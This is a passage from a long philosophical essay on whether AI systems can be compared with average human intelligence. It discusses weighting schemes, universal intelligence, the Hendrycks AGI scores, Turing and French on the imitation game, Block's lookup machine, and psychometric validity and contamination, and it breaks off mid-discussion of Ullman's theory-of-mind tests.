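The machine is ahead by the first method and well behind by the other two. Each method suits some purpose. A quiz team would give even more weight to factual knowledge, while a warehouse manager who needs someone to find the right shelf and follow standing instructions might choose the second set of weights. For a job in which any single failure is dangerous, the ranking should be based on the weakest ability.

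The comparison also depends on the units. On the IQ scale, the machine's four percentiles correspond to about 135, 135, 87 and 75 points. These average 108, compared with 100 for the person, so a lead of under six percentile points becomes half a standard deviation. This happens because percentiles stop at 100, while scores on an IQ-type scale keep rising as a machine gets further ahead. If the machine became a thousand times better at arithmetic, its average percentile would barely change.

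Human abilities correlate, so few people have a profile like this machine's. For the same reason, psychologists can disagree about how much each ability should count and still rank people in much the same order.

### The argument against linear models

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no choice of weights would be the right one. They object to what they call the linear model, on which AI climbs a single scale from below the human level to far above it. Their argument has four premises:

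1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers.
2. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and a being can be very capable with some of them and helpless with others.
3. Nobody has a uniquely correct way to sort goals and environments into kinds, or to decide how much each kind should count.
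4. Different capacities correlate weakly, at least across different sorts of minds, so a single number loses a great deal of information.

They conclude that any ranking on one scale reflects choices that someone else could reasonably have made differently. If a scoring rule called Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible Model Y will give it a very different number.

Most researchers would accept the definition in some form, and the second premise is hard to deny. Weak correlation is more doubtful. For humans, Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several largely separate intelligences. A century of positive correlations between human abilities is evidence against his view. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel need the correlations to be weak only across different sorts of minds, and the evidence supports them there.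 We could infer a lot about a person who multiplies ten-digit numbers in her head, but almost nothing else about a pocket calculator that multiplies them.

The argument depends mostly on the lack of correct weights. One response is to count only the goals and environments that matter to people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this anthropocentric, and note that humans fail in the deep sea and cannot detect electric fields in water. Their objection has less force against the phrase "as intelligent as an average human", which openly takes humans as the standard. Yet even a purely human list of tasks needs weights, and the quiz team and the warehouse manager would choose different ones.

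Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds **familiar intelligence** and expect AI to be **strange intelligence**, which combines superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. An image classifier might recognise thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that one such mistake doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't prove that humans lack it. If Toby Walsh is right that Astra fails at things an eight-year-old can do, that alone would not show that it lacks general intelligence. Nor would a high IQ score show that it has the abilities that usually come with such a score in people. A broad pattern of failures would still be evidence against general intelligence, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it by breadth.

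### Chimpanzees and rough orders

*Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, defends talk of levels of intelligence by pointing out that humans send rockets into orbit while chimpanzees do not write even bad scientific papers. It argues that aliens with a technological civilisation might be worse than us at abstract mathematics and better at chess, or think faster but have poorer memories. They would still have whatever enabled humans to build a civilisation, and "human level" is a useful name for that capacity.

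In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) attribute human achievement to communities that share knowledge through language, especially in writing. Apart from complex language, they find the ingredients of human intelligence in many other animals, at least to some degree. Nobody builds a rocket alone, and people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or iron. The gap between a rocket and a stick for catching termites therefore partly measures knowledge that earlier generations accumulated.

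The chimpanzee argument shows that some comparisons between minds are clear enough without exact weights. It is less helpful for comparing minds with different strengths, such as a human and a machine that writes scientific papers but cannot remember last week's instructions. The average human has not built a civilisation either, so the argument leaves open what an individual must be able to do to count as human-level.

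A more precise defence of ranking starts with cases where one mind is at least as good as another at everything. That mind then scores at least as high overall, whatever weights we give the abilities, as long as no weight is negative. Comparing minds this way gives what mathematicians call a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. It ranks a healthy adult above her two-year-old self on most lists of mental abilities, but it doesn't rank the machine with percentiles of 99, 99, 20 and 5 against the person at 50.

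If all ways of dividing the weight among the four abilities are equally likely, only about 60 per cent of them put that machine ahead of the person. If the machine improved to 99, 99, 60 and 45, it would still be worse than the person at remembering instructions, but over 99 per cent of weightings would put it ahead. Someone who insisted that only memory for instructions counts would need a special reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel may be right that no scale is free of arbitrary choices, but we can still trust a ranking when nearly all the reasonable choices lead to it.

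This defence depends on the list of abilities. Adding ten kinds of factual knowledge to the list would favour the machine, and adding ten kinds of memory would favour the person. Anyone designing a principled score would have to settle both which abilities to include and how to weight them.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) without mentioning humans at all. As Fletcher and Khan note, their definition avoids tying intelligence to human likeness, a body or any particular task. They imagine an agent that acts in every environment a computer could simulate and receives rewards there. Its intelligence is

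Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

The length of a program depends on the **reference machine**, the idealised computer that runs it. Suppose that on one reference machine the shortest program for noughts and crosses has 3 bits and the shortest program for a certain maze has 6. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/64, so an agent that masters only noughts and crosses scores 0.125 from these two environments, and one that masters only the maze scores about 0.016. On another reference machine, which has mazes built in, the lengths might be swapped, which would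 reverse the ranking.

The choice of reference machine can greatly change an environment's weight, because the weight depends exponentially on program length. A translation program of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so the choice hardly matters for many purposes in computer science. Here, however, a translator of 100 bits could change the weight by a factor of 2 to the power of 100, a number with 31 digits.

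In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much scores on Legg and Hutter's measure can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score, can score close to the minimum when it is built using one reference machine and judged by another. Conversely, any agent a computer could run, however foolish, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. For example, a reference machine can make a world that permanently punishes every departure from a fixed routine extremely short to describe. That world then gets nearly all the weight, so an agent that mindlessly follows the routine scores near the top. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is subjective.

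A defender could reply that we should replace such contrived reference machines with a simple, ordinary one. That would exclude the worst cases, but the values of K given by ordinary programming languages also differ by many bits, and there is no agreed way to choose among the languages. This is a mathematical version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem of Model X and Model Y. In practice, no program can compute K for every environment either. Legg and Hutter's formula makes the idea of general intelligence precise, but nobody can use it to place a chatbot and an average human on the same scale.

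### Ten human abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from factor analyses of human test scores. The theory puts general intelligence, or g, at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. The paper uses ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so a system that meets the standard on all ten scores 100 per cent.

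| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 a year earlier. The totals are therefore not direct evidence about Astra.

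*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework for specifying its standard, a well-educated adult. This is a higher standard than an average adult, so a system could match the average human and still score below 100 per cent.

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks at least as high under any set of weights. The claim that GPT-5 had not yet matched a well-educated adult holds under almost any set of weights. Each ability has a maximum score of 10 points, so superhuman arithmetic can't make up for a zero in memory. GPT-5 would reach 100 per cent only if all the weight fell on reading, writing and mathematics.

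GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is less secure. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, so speed counts for as much as reasoning. Changing how the scores are combined affects the total far more than small changes to the list of abilities do. Merging the two kinds of long-term memory into one ability, for example, would raise the total only to about 61 per cent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strong abilities hide a severe weakness. He recalculated the scores with a family of averages that fall, to different degrees, when scores are uneven. He used an earlier set of figures, in which GPT-5's plain average was 58 per cent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, was 16 per cent for GPT-5. The harmonic mean, which falls further when scores are uneven, was 0. GPT-4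 got 0 on both. Fourati's preferred score averages over the whole family, giving 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

Penalising severe weaknesses makes sense, since a person who could store no new memories would struggle in most jobs whatever her other talents. But the 16 per cent depends heavily on how Fourati handled a zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so he replaced GPT-5's zero with a tiny positive value. Using 1 per cent instead would give about 39 per cent. He also notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10 and 18 per cent depending on the version. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

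Changing the weights cannot fix one limitation of the list of abilities. Factor analysis detects abilities from differences among people, so it finds nothing where people hardly differ. For example, almost every adult can tell which of two people in a room is speaking to her, so a test of this would produce no factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, on the rubrics that Romero and colleagues used, makes the related point that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults. Hendrycks and colleagues do include some questions that nearly any adult could answer, such as what happens when you drop a glass bottle on concrete. But a list that psychologists developed to tell people apart may leave out many of the abilities people share, and a machine could lack some of these and still score 100 per cent.

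## Being at human level and being like a human

A machine can perform tasks at a human's level, which is all the task reading requires, without having the humanlike mind that the kind reading requires. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 measure only level. Alan Turing's test, the best-known test for machines, mixes the two readings because it requires a machine to pass for a person.

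### Turing's game and his child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. He chose typed messages because they hide looks and voices, and he wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

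A machine that plays this game has to match human weaknesses as well as strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that instantly gave the right sum would reveal that it was not human. Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. Success would therefore count in a machine's favour, but failure would be only weak evidence that it cannot think.

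He also suggested that, to build such a machine, it might be easier to program a child's mind and teach it than to program an adult's, since an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. This is the "child machine" that Brockman recalled. It would have no legs, and perhaps no eyes, but Turing thought this mattered little, because Helen Keller had been educated despite losing her sight and hearing at 19 months. She learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Turing concluded that education requires only some means of communication in both directions.

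Helen Keller learned a great deal without sight or hearing. But she still had touch, smell and movement, and had seen and heard for her first year and a half, so her case doesn't show that communication alone is enough. Turing thought a machine would need some upbringing, and his first estimate was that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

### French's argument

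In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French argued that Turing's test is nearly useless because only something that had lived as humans live could pass it. He accepted, though, that any machine that passed would be intelligent.

French imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers have a test for flying like a local seagull, and French thought Turing's game was likewise a test for thinking like a human.

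French's first premise is that some simple questions, which he called **subcognitive**, draw on associations below the level of conscious thought. One such question asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugly" is as the name a child might give a favourite teddy bear. Most people find it rather good, though they would rate it terrible for a glamorous film star. It calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", and in a child's bedroom even "ugly" suggests the Ugly Duckling. An interrogator could put 50 to 100 such questions to a group of people beforehand, average their ratings and then ask both players the same questions. The player whose answers are closer to the averages is almost certainly the human.

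The second premise is that only a being that has experienced the world as people do would have these associations in the right strengths. Programmers could not enter them by hand, because the number of possible made-up names is unlimited. French thought that even a person with eyes on his knees would give himself away, because his experiences of riding a bicycle or walking down a crowded corridor would have been so different.

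French's third premise is that these questions can't be banned as unfair, because nobody could separate them from questions about categories, analogies and jokes, which rely on the same associations. When we rate dry leaves as a hiding place, we think of children in autumn, though no definition of a leaf mentions children. Any reasonably broad test will therefore include questions that expose the machine. French concluded that the test detects human intelligence, shaped by a particular culture, and is of little use for detecting intelligence in general. In a later paper, *Peeking behind the screen*, he wrote that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a human could pass.

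### Traces without the life

The second premise is the weakest. People write down much of what they experience, and a program might pick up their associations from the writing. Turney (2001) tried this in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, using a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. Of the 508,833 pages containing both "teddy" and "bear", 421 had a capitalised word beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "bear". Similar searches found 4 pages out of 21,682 for a film accountant and 1 out of 12,216 for a glamorous actress. Turney scaled the rates so that the lowest became 1 and the highest became 10, which gave the accountant a 2. French had put the three in the same order.

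The two lower ratings depend on five pages, and many of the 421 pages were presumably about bears called Fluffy. But that is close to French's own explanation of why the name works. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that Turney's method failed even on other simple questions of this kind because it did not account for context or how concepts are related. Language models use context, so this criticism applies much less to them.

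In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's game with three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Each interrogator messaged a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. If interrogators could not tell the difference, they would mistake the machine for the human half the time.

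| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, knows little about the world and usually answers in fewer than five words. With it, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than they chose the real person. Without it, they still identified the human only 64 per cent of the time, within Turing's forecast of no more than 70 per cent.

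This is strong evidence that a machine can pass a five-minute test without having lived a human life. It is weaker evidence against French's second premise, because few interrogators asked anything like his questions. Most made small talk, and only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The median game had eight messages, compared with French's 50 to 100 ratings. A taciturn teenager also gives an interrogator little evidence to judge by. Asking a current model to rate a hundred new names would test the premise directly. The names would have to be new because Flugly is probably in the model's training data.

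However, the results support French's comparison with seagulls. Removing the persona halved GPT-4.5's success rate, but it almost certainly didn't make the model half as intelligent. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of "humanlikeness" and add that some of the most accurate interrogators picked the human because that person didn't know something.

If a model also passed French's longer version, it would have learned the traces of a human life from text, without living one. Similarly, a doctor who has never had a migraine can learn from her patients that light hurts and smells cause nausea, and she could answer most questions about migraines as a sufferer would. Her answers are evidence that somebody has had migraines, but not that she has. They are also evidence that she has understood her patients, especially if she answers well about a situation none of them described. In the same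 way, good ratings of new names would show that a model can apply human associations to new cases, which is part of intelligence, but not that it had lived a human life.

Text may leave out some of what shapes human judgment. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* says that, according to law professors, language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter attributes this to models learning from written judgments, which omit some of the judges' real reasons. A blog comment is thin evidence, but the explanation is plausible, and it could also apply wherever people seldom write down what guides them.

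### Stored replies and a man without a past

Two thought experiments separate traits that normally go together in people. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that somebody could type in an hour. After each message from the interrogator, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, then types the next line. The machine would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had worked out every reply in advance.

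Nobody could build Block's machine. Claude Shannon estimated that English leaves a writer roughly one bit of choice per letter. By that estimate, an interrogator who types 300 letters can choose among about 10⁹⁰ sensible sequences, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine's size doesn't affect it. If he is right, whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

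Block's machine looks up its replies instead of working them out. A childhood would not make it intelligent if it still looked up every answer, so the example doesn't show that intelligence requires a past. It also doesn't show that language models are unintelligent. They are far too small to store a reply to every conversation, so they must compute most of their replies some other way, and any argument about their intelligence has to address whether that way is good enough.

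The philosopher Donald Davidson described the opposite case in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends by name and goes on writing philosophy. Davidson argued that it could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, or mean anything by "house", because it had never learned the word. He concluded that it had no thoughts at all.

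Swampman would match Davidson's score on any test and learn a new card game just as quickly. So in the story, the right physical structure is enough for these abilities, however it came about. This counts against the strong causal claim that only a human upbringing could produce them. But the story doesn't help engineers, because Swampman's structure is a chance copy of one that Davidson's life produced.

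The Swampman story doesn't settle the constitutive claim. "Recognise" and "remember" do seem to require a past, as "veteran" does, but it is less obvious that "reason" does. If Swampman proved a theorem that Davidson had never seen, it would be hard to say what was missing from its reasoning. Davidson's verdict also doesn't clearly apply to language models. They are built very differently from a brain, but they have a history, in which they learned the word "house" from people who lived in houses.

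### The argument from behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues defended judging machines by what they do and argued that language models already have general intelligence. They define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either, or a human-like design or, more controversially, a body.

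Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is the Turing test level, with basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at international olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is superhuman performance, such as making revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models have reached the first two levels. Most people never reach the second, yet we readily consider them generally intelligent.

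*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, published in Daily Nous, points out that we infer that other people understand from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and calls for treating machines the same way. Philosophers call this **inference to the best explanation**. A doctor reasons this way when she sees a child's rash and concludes that the child has measles. Her conclusion is only as good as her grounds for ruling out other causes, and several critics say that machines' good answers have causes other than understanding.

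The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this objection in a comment on Daily Nous. When we judge a person intelligent, we already know that the answers come from a normal human brain, and he thinks we are entitled to use that knowledge. He compares this to recognising fruit, where a glance is enough at a greengrocer's but not if we know that people have been making convincing imitations. If one pear in a thousand were wax at the greengrocer's and nine in ten were wax in a theatre prop shop, a glance would justify confidence at the greengrocer's but very little in the prop shop.

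This evidential claim about experience seems right. It gives us a reason to test machines more thoroughly than people, much as a customer in the prop shop might bite a pear to check that it is real. Maudlin goes further and says that no output could be enough to show intelligence, because a giant table of stored answers could produce the same output. But such a table would be too large to fit in the universe, so it is not a serious rival explanation of what an actual system does. He may be right that behaviour does not define intelligence, but it could still be very good evidence of it.

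In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison between people and machines is asymmetrical. We have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation of people's cognitive behaviour, but we do have one for language models. Engineers built them to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without appealing to understanding. To establish artificial general intelligence, researchers would need evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

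This standard is too strict. If a complete account of nerve cells one day explained everything people do, it would not follow that people had never been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain why it solves one geometry problem and fails at another. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci is right that we know much more about how a model came about than about how a brain works, but that knowledge doesn't yet provide a rival explanation of particular answers.

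In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that high scores on familiar tests do not establish flexibility in new situations, and that chatbots have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. They also warn that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons in a 1964 experiment learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen, but few would conclude that they could reason about people.

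A good example is a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict but used different criteria. When the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers. Comparing only the verdicts they agreed on would not have revealed these differences.

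Chen and colleagues say that intelligence need not follow the human design, so a different process alone is no objection to their view. The difference matters here because it leads to worse judgments when evidence is scarce. It also shows in behaviour when tests include cases where the two processes should produce different results. So the example is a good argument against relying on the usual tests, but not against judging machines by behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also list weaknesses of the models of early 2026, such as trouble with long tasks, but those criticisms will become outdated sooner than the argument about process.

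### Intelligence as a process

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, make process part of the definition. On their view, intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and a finished product is only its trace. They distinguish three ways in which a machine might match a person:

- **Weak equivalence** means that the two produce the same outputs. This is all that a Turing test can show.
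- **Strong equivalence** means that their activity shares seven features, even if a brain and a computer carry them out differently.
- **Hard equivalence** means that they follow the same step-by-step procedure on the same basic design. Richardson and colleagues consider this neither attainable nor desirable for AI.

A joiner building her first staircase could show all seven features. She cuts a trial step, throws it away, and comes back the following week remembering what she learned from it. She puts off the next cut while two measurements don't match, and changes her plan when a board turns out to be warped. She decides whether a staircase is right for the house, defends her design to the builder, and approaches her next staircase differently because of this one.

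Richardson and colleagues rated nine kinds of AI system on these features. They found that some systems generate and revise attempts, and coding agents respond to the results of their actions. None of the nine decides for itself which problem is worth solving. The final feature, lasting change in the solver, is also missing because deployed networks stay fixed and notes only give them more to look up. The researchers suggest testing for it by giving a system a similar problem in a later session without its notes.

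If they are right, one version of the constitutive claim is true, because intelligence consists partly of a kind of activity. But that activity need not include a human childhood. They find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms choosing a nest and, in part, in reinforcement learning. They think engineers could build more of it into machines. Swampman could begin the cycle immediately, but Block's machine never could, because it only looks up answers.

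The definition doesn't match how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent". We call a mathematician intelligent even while she is asleep, and we don't think less of her if she sees a solution at once. Richardson and colleagues use the word for an activity, and explicitly not for a stored ability that we infer from results. They accept that a solver with a worse answer could score higher on their features. Someone who says that a machine is as intelligent as an average human is usually comparing abilities, so the seven features are more useful as evidence of ability than as a definition. For example, when an agent notices that its plan has failed and finds a better one, we learn how it copes with failure, which we could not have learned if its first answer had been correct.

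## What a human test shows when a machine takes it

A right answer doesn't show how the test-taker found it. This is usually manageable when psychologists test people, because they have a century of evidence about what right answers mean in people. Much of that evidence doesn't apply when a machine takes the same test.

### When a score measures something

A test is **valid** if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets two conditions for this. The attribute has to exist, and differences in it have to cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, because heat makes the liquid in it expand. A correlation alone is not enough. Children with bigger feet know more words because feet and vocabulary both grow with age, but foot size does not measure vocabulary. Borsboom and colleagues therefore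 want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score.

The more common view among testing experts is that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score. A spelling test, for example, may support a conclusion about spelling but not one about intelligence. Under both views, someone who concludes from a machine's score that the machine reasons well needs evidence about machines rather than schoolchildren.

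Tests for people also rely on human abilities developing in a fairly predictable order. A five-year-old who can work out where a character in a story will look for a lost toy can almost certainly also recognise her mother, find the bathroom and understand that a toy under a blanket still exists. Children normally acquire these abilities earlier, so the tester, like the driving examiner, can infer far more from a pass than the test covers.

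### Equal ability and equal chances

**Measurement invariance** is the condition that test-takers of equal ability have equal chances on each item, whatever group they belong to:

P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

An arithmetic problem about cricket scores could be harder for American children than for English children who are just as good at arithmetic, because the American children first have to work out what an over is. The problem would then fail the condition of invariance, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat as necessary for any valid comparison between groups, including a comparison between people and language models.

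Psychologists often describe test answers with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where p is the chance of passing an item, a is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. A person with an ability of 0 has a 50 per cent chance of passing an item with a difficulty of 0. Now suppose that a language model also has an ability of 0, but training has made this item easier for it, so that b is −3. The model passes 95 per cent of the time. Anyone who scores it using the human difficulty will conclude that its ability is 3, and so credit it with three units of ability it lacks. If people's abilities have a standard deviation of one unit, this is the difference between an IQ of 100 and an IQ of 145.

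When training has made only some of the items easier for a model, the pattern of its answers shows this. Suppose a test has 20 items that all have a difficulty of 0 for people, but ten of them have a difficulty of −3 for a model with an ability of 0. The model will get about 14.5 right, as would a person with an ability of about 1. But the model would get nine or ten of the easier items right and five of the others, while the person would get about seven right in each group. Psychologists look for such differences, which they call differential item functioning, when they check a test for bias.

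But if training has made every item three units easier, the model's answers look exactly like those of a person with an ability of 3. Analyzing that test alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as results on new items or on other tasks that need the same ability.

### Three ways a good score can mislead

A chatbot may score well on a test because the test items were in its training data, a problem researchers call **contamination**. Developers train models on much of the public web, including published tests, answer keys and articles that discuss them. In April 2025 the website Tracking AI, which regularly gives IQ tests to chatbots, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on a public IQ test from Mensa Norway and 116 on a test that had never been online. Contamination could explain the 20-point gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the two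 tests also differ in their questions and norms. Even the lower score is hard to interpret because IQ norms depend on age, so whoever scores a chatbot has to choose an age for it.

A machine can also benefit from its developers' knowledge of a test without having seen the exact items. As François Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), developers can look at a type of question, work out how to solve it and write the solution into a program. Thomas Evans did much the same in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, so its score was good evidence of his own reasoning.

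A machine may also reach the answer by a different route from the one the test is meant to measure. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), a position paper from the company Evolutionairy AI, lists several alternatives to reasoning, including memorised patterns, a search with tools and chance associations between words. The route can be as simple as giving the same answer to every question. Personality questionnaires usually ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reverse the scores for some of them, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for sociability and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. If half the statements are reversed, a program that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other, which averages 3. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program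 would look like an average human despite having no personality.

Even if a machine has the ability that a test measures, its score may not predict the other abilities that the same score predicts in people. Somebody who passes a bar exam has usually learned that a lawyer must not invent precedents, so the examiners needn't test for this separately. Sühr and colleagues worry that news of language models passing the bar exam encourages the kind of trust that led three lawyers to cite fake cases produced by an AI system, for which a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned them. A model's answers about contract law could be entirely sound and still be poor evidence that its citations are real.

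### Giving machines an age

People are tempted to use Binet and Simon's idea of mental age to describe a machine as clever as a child of a certain age. In 2015 Stellan Ohlsson and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago gave the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children to ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. ConceptNet could not read the questions, so the researchers wrote programs to turn them into queries. The resulting verbal IQ was average for a four-year-old and below average for children aged five to seven.

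ConceptNet did best on vocabulary and on saying what two things have in common, and worst on reasoning from clues and explaining everyday practices. When the clues described a big yellowish-brown African cat whose males have manes, its top five answers included "dog" and "farm" but not "lion". Ohlsson and colleagues warned that the result did not show that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They recommended children's tests as one way to compare AI systems with each other.

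Michal Kosinski of Stanford University made more ambitious claims about language models and **theory of mind**, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Psychologists often test for it with a **false-belief task**. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally's belief is now false will say she will look in the basket. Most children learn to do this at about four or five.

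Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave models 40 theory-of-mind tasks. A 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of them, which he compared to the performance of children aged three and a half. A January 2022 version solved 70 per cent, which he compared to that of six-year-olds. Ullman (2023) reports in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that Kosinski first put the newest model, GPT-3.5, at the level of nine-year-olds.

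Kosinski later made the test much stricter in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). He added three similar stories to each false-belief story in which the character's belief was true, then added a reversed version of each of the four, for example by swapping what was in the bag with what was on its label. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which Kosinski again compared to the performance of six-year-olds. By his earlier comparison, 20 per cent would put GPT-3.5 below the level of a child of three and a half, although he had previously put it at nine years old and the model had not got worse since.

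According to Kosinski's preprint of the same study, the 40 tasks had 640 prompts, or 16 each. If a model's errors were independent, it could answer 90 per cent of the prompts correctly and still solve only about 19 per cent of the tasks, because 0.9 to the power of 16 is 0.19. To solve 75 per cent of the tasks, it would have to answer about 98 per cent of the prompts correctly. Requiring all 16 answers to be correct is a good way to catch a model that always names the place where the object isn't. But Kosinski took the figure for six-year-olds from past studies of children. If those children had fewer questions to get right, the comparison is too harsh on GPT-4.

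A fairer comparison gives models and humans the same questions, as van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) did in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. They tested 11 models alongside children aged seven to ten, and GPT models trained to follow instructions often did better than the children. The scores are comparable, but they don't show that the same ability produced them.

### Popcorn in a transparent bag

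Ullman tested whether GPT-3.5 was reasoning about beliefs by changing details of Kosinski's stories. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Kosinski had found that GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability to the correct continuation, that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 98 per cent probability to the correct answer, that John thinks the cat is in the basket.

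Ullman's changes should have reversed the answers, or at least made the model less confident.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old, now wrong, belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
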